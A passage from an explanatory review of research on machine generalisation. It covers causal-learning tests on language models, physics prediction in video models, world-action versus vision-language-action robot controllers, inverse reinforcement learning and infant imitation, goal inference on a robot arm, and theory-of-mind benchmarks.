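GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. When it succeeded with the AND rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remained below the "top" human performers, but they defined that group as people with perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten it.

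Choosing the tests also helped people. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. A third group planned tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded. Planning a test is evidently not enough without seeing its result, though the mismatch may also have confused this group.

Another common mistake is to choose tests that cannot prove a favoured guess wrong. Suppose objects A and B together turn the machine on, and a learner guesses that either would be enough. Testing A and B again with object C added can't refute the guess, but testing A alone can. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses a version of the blicket game to measure this confirmation bias in language models. It compares how many of a model's tests are compatible with its current guess and how many are incompatible.

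Models do not copy every human bias, however. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on problems where two independent causes can produce the same effect. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each have a 30% chance of wetting a lawn overnight, and nothing else can wet it. If the lawn is wet, the probability that the sprinkler ran rises to 59%. Learning that it rained should bring that probability back down to 30%. People usually lower their estimate too little, but most of the models did not show this bias. They followed the stated rules more strictly, while people seemed to allow for causes that the problem had not mentioned, which is often sensible outside a test.

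### Recall or understanding

Psychologists have published many papers about blickets, and language models have probably learned from some of them. In 2023 Yiu and colleagues found that some systems cited the group's own articles as the source of their answers, but those early models still failed to infer the right rules from children's tests. Samiei and colleagues later called the objects "nexioms" so that prior knowledge of the task would help less.

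A model can still recognise a familiar puzzle under a new name, but it cannot recall the answer when the experimenter chooses different objects each time. At most, it can recall a method, such as testing every object alone, which it must still apply to new results. GPT-5's success therefore shows that it can gather evidence and draw the right conclusion from it, but not that it could discover a kind of rule that nobody had described to it.

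The easiest blicket tests no longer reveal much about current systems. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent solved the basic OR problems in every run. A more informative test would use a rule other than AND or OR, such as one where the machine works only when exactly one blicket is on it. Removing an object could then turn the machine on, and a learner that considered only AND and OR would never find a rule that fits.

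Researchers can also design tests in which familiar knowledge leads to the wrong answer, as Ullman did with the transparent bag of popcorn. Yiu and colleagues note that young children can learn causal relations that contradict their expectations about physics. If a model learned such a relation from a few trials of its own, recall would be unlikely to explain its success, because most human writing would have led it to expect something else.

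## Does learning to predict the physical world improve generalisation?

Tests of surprise show whether a system detects an impossible event, but not whether what it has learned about physics helps in unfamiliar situations. If learning to predict helps, a system's predictions should stay accurate when speeds, objects or scenes differ from those in its training data. Robots that learn to predict should also perform better on new tasks and in new places than similar robots that don't.

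### Predictions outside the training range

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues tested predictions on physics simple enough to check exactly. They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball flying in an arc, then trained video diffusion models on up to 3 million of these clips. Each model received the first few frames and generated the rest, and the researchers compared the generated ball's speed with its speed in the simulation.

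The best models were almost perfect for sizes and speeds within the training range. Their errors were roughly ten times larger outside that range, and neither bigger networks nor more data eliminated this difference.

This failure is striking because the law is so simple. A ball moving at constant speed covers the same distance in every frame. Suppose the training speeds run from 1 to 4 metres per second and a new ball moves at 6. A network that had learned the law would keep the ball at 6, while one that copies the most similar training clip would slow it to about 4. Kang and colleagues' models behaved more like the second network. They matched clips mainly by colour, then by size, speed and shape, so an object could turn into a different shape that had the same colour in training.

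The models did better when only the combination of objects was new. In another experiment, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations. Human raters judged 67% of the best model's videos of unseen combinations to be physically wrong after it trained on 6 combinations, and 10% after it trained on 60.

This result is encouraging because new situations in everyday life often consist of familiar things in a new arrangement. But the training set covered 60 of the 70 possible combinations. With 1,000 kinds of object there would be about 41 billion combinations of four, and no training set could cover a similar share.

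Video models also have difficulty combining physical laws. When a ball falls and then hits another, its speed at the end of the fall determines what happens in the collision. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that the models generally did worse on sequences that combine laws like this than on scenes that test one law. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the same laws apply to both.

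### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can make accurate predictions without having learned the underlying law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses almost 80 years before Isaac Newton published the law of gravity that explains them. Someone who knows only Kepler's ellipses can predict where a planet will be next month, but not how a spacecraft will move when it passes between two planets.

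Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which kind of knowledge a neural network acquires. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of orbiting planets, and it predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

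*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that already relied on this law should have learned the new task from a few examples. Instead, its predicted forces were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula to describe them, they found a different and physically meaningless one for each sample of solar systems.

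The result fits Nayebi's point that competence requires only the distinctions that a system's tasks test. Predicting the next position in an orbit does not require learning a force law that also applies elsewhere. The network may have contained some information about forces, but it did not use that information in the new task, as generalisation would require.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply by Ziming Liu and colleagues, suggests that the failure depends on how researchers train the network. When they had a transformer predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to its inputs during training, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to a long stretch of orbit and instead developed an internal representation of the force. The same kind of network can therefore learn either Kepler's description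 or something closer to Newton's, depending on which solution its training makes easier.

### Two kinds of robot controller

Robots are a more direct test because researchers can measure what they achieve in new situations. Most recent work compares two kinds of controller. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model trained on images and text and learns to output actions. A world-action model (WAM) usually starts from a video generator and learns to predict future observations as well as actions.

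Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, express the difference in terms of probabilities. If *h*ₜ is the current state and *a*ₜ the next action, a VLA learns

*p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ),

whereas many WAMs learn

*p*(*h*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ) · *g*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁).

The first factor predicts how the scene will change. The second, called inverse dynamics, predicts which action would produce that change. If the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf, the predicted frames show the gripper lifting the cup, and inverse dynamics gives the arm movements. Other WAMs predict the frames and actions together, and some predict the future only during training.

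A WAM might generalise better because videos are plentiful, while recordings that include a robot's commands are scarce. A video generator may already have learned from the web how a towel folds, so the robot would only have to learn how to move its own arm to fold one. Captioned still images contain much less information than videos about how things move.

### DreamZero's results on new tasks

The best-known evidence for this argument comes from NVIDIA's *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DreamZero, a WAM built on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It predicts 1.6 seconds of video and actions at a time. After the robot acts, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video do not build up from one prediction to the next.

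Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They tested it in another location with unfamiliar objects. Ten tasks were familiar, such as folding shirts, and ten were new, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. Each controller made 80 attempts at each set. The scores measure average progress through a task, so unfinished attempts earn partial credit.

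| Controller | Familiar tasks in new places | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best VLA with earlier robot training | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| VLAs without earlier robot training | near 0% | below 1% |

The VLAs were GR00T N1.6, also from NVIDIA, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. All of them trained on the same 500 hours with a similar amount of computation. The stronger versions of the VLAs had also trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots, so DreamZero won with less robot data. These pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some partial credit.

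DreamZero's failures suggest that it uses its predictions. Most began with a mistake in the generated video, and the robot then did what the video showed. In a smaller experiment on easy tasks, a version with 14 billion parameters made 50% progress and one with 5 billion made 21%, because the smaller one generated errors more often. VLAs of similar sizes made no progress.

A second test used a single-armed robot and a public dataset. On 20 new tasks, DreamZero made 49% progress, compared with 33% for π0.5 and 31% for GR00T N1.6. Out of 40 attempts each, DreamZero completed nine (22.5%), GR00T five (12.5%) and π0.5 three (7.5%). With so few successes, chance could explain much of this difference.

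Ye and colleagues attribute DreamZero's advantage to predicting video and actions together. But the video generator had learned from a huge amount of footage that the VLAs never received. That footage may have included people untying shoelaces, in which case the network had already seen the task, even though the robot had never done it. To separate the effect of learning to predict from that of more relevant footage, researchers would have to train a VLA on the same footage without prediction.

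DreamZero can also learn from video that contains no robot commands. When Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, its average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Doing tasks after a few demonstrations is also easier than doing them without any.

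### OpenWAM's opposite result

*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse. WAMs did better in scenes like those they had trained on, but VLAs generalised better. The paper's cleanest comparison is between StarVLA, a VLA, and Fast-WAM, a WAM that uses prediction only during training. Neither had general robot training before learning the test tasks.

The comparison uses two sets of simulated tasks. LIBERO uses a single robot arm, and RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks with changes to the camera, lighting and other conditions.

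| Test | Are the scenes like the training data? | StarVLA | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Yes | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| RoboTwin, after training on plain and varied scenes | Yes | 88.3% | 91.9% |
| RoboTwin plain scenes, after training on plain scenes | Yes | 46.5% | 77.8% |
| RoboTwin varied scenes, after training on plain scenes | No | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus | No | 74.1% | 51.5% |

Both controllers almost always failed in the varied RoboTwin scenes, so that row provides little evidence about which generalises better. The evidence against Fast-WAM comes mainly from LIBERO-Plus, where it scored 36 points below StarVLA when the camera moved and 35 points below when the images contained noise, but only 5 points below when the robot arm started in a different position.

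Wang and colleagues' own WAM, OpenWAM-α, had a similar weakness. On LIBERO-Plus it succeeded 97% of the time under changed lighting, but only 34% with a moved camera and 40% with noisy images. They suggest this is because it had trained on little data from single-armed robots, and because it predicts detailed video several frames ahead, so small visual errors can accumulate.

Other WAMs avoid this weakness. ImageWAM predicts only one future frame and scored 83.1% on LIBERO-Plus without general robot training. Being-H0.7, which uses the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, scored 82.1%. These results fit the explanation, but the models differ in many other ways, and Being-H0.7 also trained on far more varied data from single-armed robots.

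The real-robot results in *OpenWAM* favour WAMs. In 120 attempts with a single arm, OpenWAM-α succeeded 82.5% of the time and π0.5 55.0%. Wang and colleagues also varied the objects, layout, lighting or background in tests on a robot with human-like hands, a type missing from OpenWAM-α's general training. OpenWAM-α stacked a toy tower in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for π0.5, and put away shuttlecocks in 4 of 15, compared with 3 of 15. The numbers are small, but π0.5 showed no sign of generalising better.

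### Which part of a world-action model helps?

Wang and colleagues also varied single parts of their own model. It has one stream of computation for video and another for actions, and the researchers can block information from passing between them:

| Information allowed between streams | Average success on RoboTwin |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| From actions to video | 87.6% |
| From video to actions | 92.4% |
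| Both ways | 92.2% |

Letting the action stream use the video stream's features therefore adds about five points. This is good evidence that those features help the robot to act, but not that they help it generalise, because the model had trained on both plain and varied scenes. The gain was also almost the same in plain scenes (4.9 points) and varied ones (5.1).

The timing of the prediction mattered less. None of the schedules that generated more of the video first beat generating the video and actions at the same pace. Finishing the video first might have helped if the robot used it as a plan, so the benefit may come mostly from what the network learns during training, although DreamZero's failures suggest that some robots do follow their predicted video closely.

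Wang and colleagues also tested generalisation directly. They trained some versions of the model on 600 hours of other recordings before teaching them the RoboTwin tasks in plain scenes. This extra training improved results modestly in plain scenes and much more in varied ones. Training on robot recordings alone gave the best results in plain scenes, but replacing 350 of the 600 hours with first-person video of people using their hands gave better results in varied scenes.

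The human video contains no robot commands, so it must have helped mainly by teaching the model how scenes look and change. This is some of the best evidence in *OpenWAM* that learning to predict helps with generalisation, because the total number of hours stayed the same. But the human video was also more varied, and the model might have gained as much from equally varied still images.

Wang and colleagues conclude that performance in new conditions depends mainly on whether the training data include something similar. If they are right, some of what looks like generalisation comes from having seen similar conditions in training. For example, a test with a moved camera is hardly out of distribution for a model trained on many camera positions.

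### Seven changes to the scene

LIBERO-Plus has become a common way to compare controllers. It contains 10,030 episodes, each with a change to the camera, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the layout or the image noise. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare VLAs and WAMs, and built a similar test from RoboTwin 2.0. The table shows some of their results, including those for MOTUS, a hybrid that combines a video generator with a vision-language model.

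| Test | Controller | Original scenes | Changed scenes | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 85.7% | 11.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Cosmos-Policy (WAM) | 98.5% | 82.2% | 16.3 |
| LIBERO-Plus | GE-Act (WAM) | 94.4% | 80.3% | 14.1 |
| LIBERO-Plus | X-VLA (VLA) | 98.1% | 71.4% | 26.7 |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | LingBot-VA (WAM) | 92.1% | 74.2% | 17.9 |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | MOTUS (hybrid) | 87.0% | 71.5% | 15.5 |
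| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | π0.5 (VLA) | 78.4% | 58.6% | 19.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | X-VLA (VLA) | 65.6% | 53.1% | 12.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that WAMs are robust, and that VLAs usually need much more varied training to match them. π0.5 had trained on data from many robots and the web, while Cosmos-Policy's only robot training was on recordings of the tasks themselves. Needing less robot data is an advantage where such data are scarce, although Cosmos-Policy also benefited from its generator's training on web video.

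The WAMs compare less favourably when judged by how far their scores fell. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 lost less than either WAM. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, LingBot-VA scored highest in changed scenes, but it had also scored highest before the changes, and X-VLA lost the fewest points. LingBot-VA's lead therefore reflects its skill at the tasks more than an ability to withstand change.

The controllers' training data also included some of the changes. Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 on all 27,500 RoboTwin demonstrations, and according to *OpenWAM*, 25,000 of these show heavily randomised scenes.

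WAMs did well when the lighting changed, for example, but much worse when the camera was moved. LingBot-VA succeeded 89.0% of the time under changed lighting and 28.9% with a moved camera, while π0.5's success rates were 49.6% and 45.6%. A cup falls the same way wherever the camera is, so if LingBot-VA's knowledge of motion were separate from the view it learned from, moving the camera should have lowered its success rate less.

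None of the seven changes affects the physics of the task, for example by making the cups heavier or the table more slippery. The tests therefore show whether a controller can still use what it has learned when the scene looks different or starts differently, which is an important part of the argument for common sense. But they do not test whether learning to predict helps a robot handle objects that behave in unfamiliar ways.

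Scores for the same system also vary between papers. *CogACT2* (2026) gives the same 82.2% for Cosmos-Policy as Zhang and colleagues, but *ResWAM* (2026) gives 71.5%. This 10.7-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between the leading systems. With 10,030 episodes, chance would typically change a score by less than half a point, so the difference must come from how the researchers set up or ran the controller.

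By late 2026 the best WAMs and VLAs had similar scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a WAM, and Wang and colleagues list 89.0% for Qwen-RobotManip, a VLA. Design also matters within each kind. *Faster-WAM* (2026) describes a WAM that uses the same video generator as Fast-WAM and does about as well on LIBERO, but generalises better on LIBERO-Plus.

### How the robots behave

Two robots can have the same success rate but act very differently. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared four WAMs with three VLAs on measures including how smoothly each robot moved and how much it disturbed objects irrelevant to the task.

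On LIBERO, Cosmos-Policy succeeded 98.0% of the time and π0.5 96.6%, but π0.5 moved irrelevant objects about 40 times as far. Predicting the future did not always reduce this movement. Fast-WAM and VLA-JEPA both predict only during training, but Fast-WAM disturbed irrelevant objects almost as much as π0.5 did, while VLA-JEPA disturbed them very little.

Mai and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. They classified each feature as memorised, reactive to the current scene, or predictive of what comes next. LingBot-VA, which predicts the future before choosing its actions, had the clearest predictive features.

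This evidence is correlational, because the controllers differ in training data and design as well as in whether they predict. The predictive features may not be the cause of the more careful behaviour. Disabling those features and checking whether the robot became clumsier would be a stronger test. The LIBERO results also come from ordinary scenes, so they do not show that the careful behaviour continues in new surroundings.

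### Changing only the prediction

DreamZero and *OpenWAM* can reach opposite conclusions because comparisons between finished controllers mix several causes:

- Backbone: a video generator and a vision-language model have learned from different data before either one controls a robot.
- Robot data: some controllers have trained on thousands of hours from many robots, others on a few hundred demonstrations.
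- Size: DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and Cosmos-Policy 2 billion.
- Type of change: an unfamiliar task requires a new movement, while a moved camera requires the same movement from a new view.

VLAs and WAMs also overlap. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applies one method to controllers built on vision-language models, image generators and video generators. Each controller learns to predict future observations during training, but only the part that chooses actions is kept when the robot runs. These controllers had the best average LIBERO-Plus score in each of the three groups, so a network doesn't have to generate video to benefit from learning to predict future observations.

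Researchers whose work The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports found no controlled study that compared the designs under identical conditions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, come closest. They took one VLA, with a vision-language model of 2 billion parameters, and trained it with and without a prediction task. The training loss with prediction is

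*L* = *L*(action) + λ[1 − cos(*ẑ*, *z*)].

Here *z* is an encoding of the frames that actually come next, *ẑ* is the network's prediction of *z*, and λ is the weight on the prediction error in the loss. The cosine is 1 when the two encodings point in the same direction, so a perfect prediction adds nothing to the loss.

Ma and colleagues tried four ways of connecting the prediction to the actions. Some train the vision-language model itself to predict, and others add a separate predictor. The table gives the range of results across the four.

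| Test | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.7% | 97.6–98.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 71.8% | 72.9–76.2% |
| RoboTwin, plain scenes as in training | 52.3% | 60.7–64.7% |
| RoboTwin, varied scenes new to the robot | 12.7% | 11.8–14.8% |
| Simulated tasks with moving objects | 10.6% | 11.9–15.5% |
| Four tasks on a real robot | 45.0% | 56.3–73.8% |

Prediction raised success on the longest tasks in plain RoboTwin scenes from 30.7% to between 47.2% and 57.0%. But the benefit was no larger in unfamiliar scenes. Prediction added 8 to 12 points in RoboTwin's plain scenes and between −1 and +2 in its varied ones.

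Measured by the share of failures it removed, prediction also helped more in familiar scenes. Adding it removed between 27% and 58% of the controller's failures on LIBERO, but only 4% to 16% on LIBERO-Plus. All four designs gained more points on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO, but the controller without prediction already succeeded at almost every LIBERO task, which left little room for improvement there.

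The result also depends on the starting model. When Ma and colleagues added prediction to π0.5, which had already trained on many robots, two designs with a separate predictor raised its success in varied RoboTwin scenes by 2 to 3 points. A design that trained π0.5's existing visual features to predict lowered its success by 5 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that the new task disrupted what π0.5 had learned about handling objects.

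Even this study does not isolate the effect of knowledge about motion. Ma and colleagues checked that prediction helped more than extra network capacity alone. But the encodings came from other large networks, so the controller may have gained better visual features rather than knowledge of how objects move. This explanation is more plausible because encoders trained on still images gave the most consistent improvements. Training an identical controller to predict the encoding of the current frame instead of future ones would test it. If that controller did just as well, learning about motion would not be the cause of the improvement.

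A fuller comparison would also keep the footage, robot data, network size and amount of training the same, and test several kinds of change separately. These should include changes to the physics, such as a heavier cup or a more slippery table, because knowledge of motion should matter most there.

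## Does inferring the intent behind behaviour improve generalisation?

A robot that can predict how objects will move still has to know what to do with them. It can learn this from a demonstration either by copying the movements or by inferring the goal and planning its own way to reach it. When the layout changes, copying should fail because the same movements end in the wrong place, whereas a robot that knows the goal can plan new movements.

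Suppose a person moves a red mug from a table to a tray and leaves a blue bowl behind. In the next scene, the table holds a blue mug and a red bowl, both in new positions. A robot that repeats the original movement will miss both objects. A robot that inferred the goal "put the mugs on the tray" will move the blue mug, while one that inferred "put the red things on the tray" will move the red bowl. Both goals fit the demonstration. If the first is 60% likely and the second 40%, a robot that acts on the more likely goal will be wrong 40% of the time.

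*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) analyses a very simple imitator that repeats the demonstrator's actions in familiar situations and acts at random in all others. If it has four possible actions in each unfamiliar situation, its chance of choosing five particular actions in a row is 1 in 1,024. A neural network trained to imitate usually does better because it can treat a new situation like a similar familiar one, but it still has no goal to plan for.

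### What children copy

Young children can complete an act they have only seen someone fail to do. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do things such as pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy. Other children saw the completed acts or control demonstrations. The children who had seen only failures still did what the adult had been trying to do, so they could not have been copying the movement or its result.

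In a second experiment, mechanical pincers pulled at the toy in the same way and slipped off. Children then pulled it apart less often than after watching a person. This suggests that they had not worked out what to do from the toy's movement alone, although the strange device may also have distracted them. Both experiments used the same toys for the demonstration and the test, so they are evidence that children infer goals, but not that doing so helps them in a new layout.

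Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds also consider why someone acts in an unusual way. Infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. They were more likely to copy her if her hands had been free than if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The researchers concluded that infants judge whether a method makes sense in the circumstances: an adult holding a blanket has to use her head, but one whose hands are free must have some other reason to.

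Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. They suspected, however, that the sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket had simply distracted the infants, so they added two conditions:

| What the infants saw | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 (29%) |
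| Hands holding the blanket, after several minutes of play with the wrapped-up adult | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, with red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Once infants were used to the blanket, they copied the head touch as often as if the adult's hands had been free, although she still could not use them. This is hard to explain if infants copy only methods the adult chose freely. The effect of the smiley faces was not statistically reliable, and the groups were small, so Beisert and colleagues go too far in saying their findings rule out the original explanation.

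Another group, including Bekkering, proposed that infants copy the head touch when the adult's posture matches their own. This does not explain the familiar-blanket result, and Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) dispute the group's evidence in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports that infants reproduced an unusual act from memory but showed no sign of rational inference. Meltzoff's experiment is therefore better evidence than the head touch that children infer intent.

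Seeing the goal first may also help children learn a method. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* describes a test in which 16-month-olds needed a rake to reach a toy car. Some watched an adult use the rake. Others first saw her stretch towards the car and say, "I can't get it". According to *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants who saw her intention first were more likely to learn to use the tool. Each group had only 14 infants, and her reaching may have helped by drawing attention to the car.

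### Learning rewards instead of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to machines. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the learner looks for one that would make the demonstrator's behaviour close to the best possible. It then uses that function to plan in a new environment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, calls this more generalisable than copying actions, but warns that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

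Justin Fu and colleagues did influential work in 2018 on transferring learned rewards to new environments. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that learns from drivers on a closed test track and must then drive on city streets. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ*E[*V*(*s*′)].

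Here *r* is the immediate reward, *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next situation, E is the average over the possible outcomes, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. We can infer from a demonstrator's choices which actions have a higher *Q*, but not how much of that *Q* comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

Someone who always walks through a park to a café, instead of along a street to a library, may like the park or may want to reach the café. If a diversion swaps the destinations, so that the park path leads to the library, she will still take the park path if she likes the park, but switch to the street if she wants the café. Observing more walks before the diversion would not separate these explanations, but observing one walk after it could. The ambiguity remains even if she plans perfectly, so it is separate from the problem of telling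 odd goals from poor planning.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that a learned reward can transfer if the demonstrations come from environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. Its method collects demonstrations first from each available environment in turn, then from those expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

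Errors in the inferred reward can also carry over into the new environment. Hao and colleagues reduce this problem by solving for the reward and the new plan together. In the usual two-stage method, a small error *ε* in the first stage affects the plan in proportion to *ε*, whereas in theirs the effect is roughly proportional to *ε*², so an error of 0.1 contributes only about 0.01. Errors from limited data remain, and the method assumes that the demonstrator chooses nearly optimally.

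### Inferring a program from one to three demonstrations

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, tested goal inference on a robot arm. Their system, RIR, represents intent as a short Python program. The program takes a description of the objects in a scene and outputs goals, their order and any constraints, such as keeping a spoon upright. RIR works in five steps:

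1. It reconstructs each demonstration as a three-dimensional scene with separate objects.
2. A vision-language model proposes several programs that could explain what the demonstrator did.
3. A planner scores how sensible the demonstrations would be if each program described the true goal.
4. The vision-language model receives the scores, along with details of what went wrong, and proposes better programs.
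5. RIR runs the best program in the new scene, where the planner works out new movements.

The scoring is a form of inverse planning, but it also favours programs that explain unusual details. Suppose only one in 20 of the easy ways to put a spoon in a cup keeps the spoon upright. A demonstration that does so is then 20 times as likely if keeping the spoon upright was part of the goal, and three such demonstrations are 8,000 times as likely.

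The planner cannot resolve every ambiguity. In the scene with the red mug and blue bowl, "put the mugs on the tray" and "put the red things on the tray" give the planner identical instructions, so both receive the same score. RIR can then choose between them only by the plausibility the vision-language model assigns to each or by preferring the shorter program. Zandonati and colleagues list ten possible explanations for a single video in which a red circle ends up in a corner.

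The first test of RIR used 35 tasks with simple two-dimensional shapes. Twenty-five were mainly spatial, such as moving all the red objects to the bottom-left corner. The other ten needed more complex rules, such as moving the circles to the top right if there is a triangle and otherwise moving the boxes there. Each inferred program had to work with three new sets of objects in five arrangements each. The baseline used the same vision-language model and scene descriptions and could revise its own answers, but it received no scores from the planner.

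| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Complex rules | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

Two extra demonstrations raised RIR's success on spatial tasks by 28 points but the baseline's by only 4, so the planner's scores seem to have let RIR use the extra evidence. RIR's advantage on complex rules is less certain, because each of the two results being compared has a standard error of about four points.

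The tasks were hard for people too. RIR identified the intended task more often with three demonstrations than people did with one. It also matched people's accuracy when it got credit if any of its five best guesses was right, but people gave only one answer each.

### RIR on a robot arm

On the real robot, Zandonati and colleagues used four longer tasks:

- sorting coloured blocks into matching bowls and putting the rest in another container
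- putting fruit in a bowl and then utensils upright in a cup
- putting utensils upright in a cup and then cans in a cardboard box
- stacking blocks in rainbow order.

RIR was tested in three trials of each task, each with different demonstrations, and the resulting programs were run with new objects, layouts and clutter. It found the right goal in 75% of trials, always for the same three tasks. In new scenes, it succeeded 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three, which was 34 and 28 percentage points more than planning baselines without the scoring.

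When the researchers removed only the scoring, success after three demonstrations fell from 57% to 10%. The 28-point gain must therefore be measured against a stronger baseline that succeeded about 29% of the time, probably one that also left the scene description out of the prompt. Zandonati and colleagues found that leaving the description out helped, and suggest that the vision-language model had been fitting its programs too closely to the demonstrated scene. None of the baselines inferred the right goal, so they succeeded only by coincidence.

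The success rates come from planning in reconstructions of real scenes, and exclude failures of physical execution. When the arm carried out its plans, it missed or dropped objects. It could not correct these errors because it followed each plan without checking the result. Crowded scenes caused planning failures even when RIR had inferred the right goal.

RIR's designers supplied its planner and its skills of picking up, moving and placing objects, and it learned no new movements. They also gave the vision-language model a ready-made function for keeping objects upright, which two of the four tasks needed. Every system in the comparison proposed a program and used a planner rather than simply copying movements. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more accurate goal inference improves generalisation, but it does not measure the advantage of inferring goals over copying.

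RIR also can't infer a goal from a failed attempt, as Meltzoff's 18-month-olds did, because it rules out any goal that the demonstrator did not reach. If someone holds a mug over a coaster but then puts it down elsewhere, RIR assigns zero probability to the mug belonging on the coaster. It can allow for a mistake only if the demonstrator later corrects it.

### Knowing what someone thinks without using it

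An assistant that works with people also has to use what it infers about them. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A language model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

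| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models often predicted behaviour from facts the person could not know. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o answered that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even when told to think step by step.

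The high scores in the first column may exaggerate the models' understanding. In every story, the person is unaware of the problem, so a model that always answers "no" would get every question about knowledge right. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on these questions but only 22.1% on questions about behaviour.

Still, reminding the models of their own answers about what the person knew raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. The models could use this information but often didn't unless reminded. The reminder helped less with judging whether an action was reasonable, where GPT-4o reached only 42.2%.

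Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small open models and found that the gap between naming mental states and applying them depends on the test. On SimpleToM, accuracy was 21 to 72 points lower on questions about behaviour and reasonableness than on questions about knowledge. On OpenToM, which uses other kinds of question, the largest gap was 8.5 points. On a third test, one model did better at applying mental states than at naming them.

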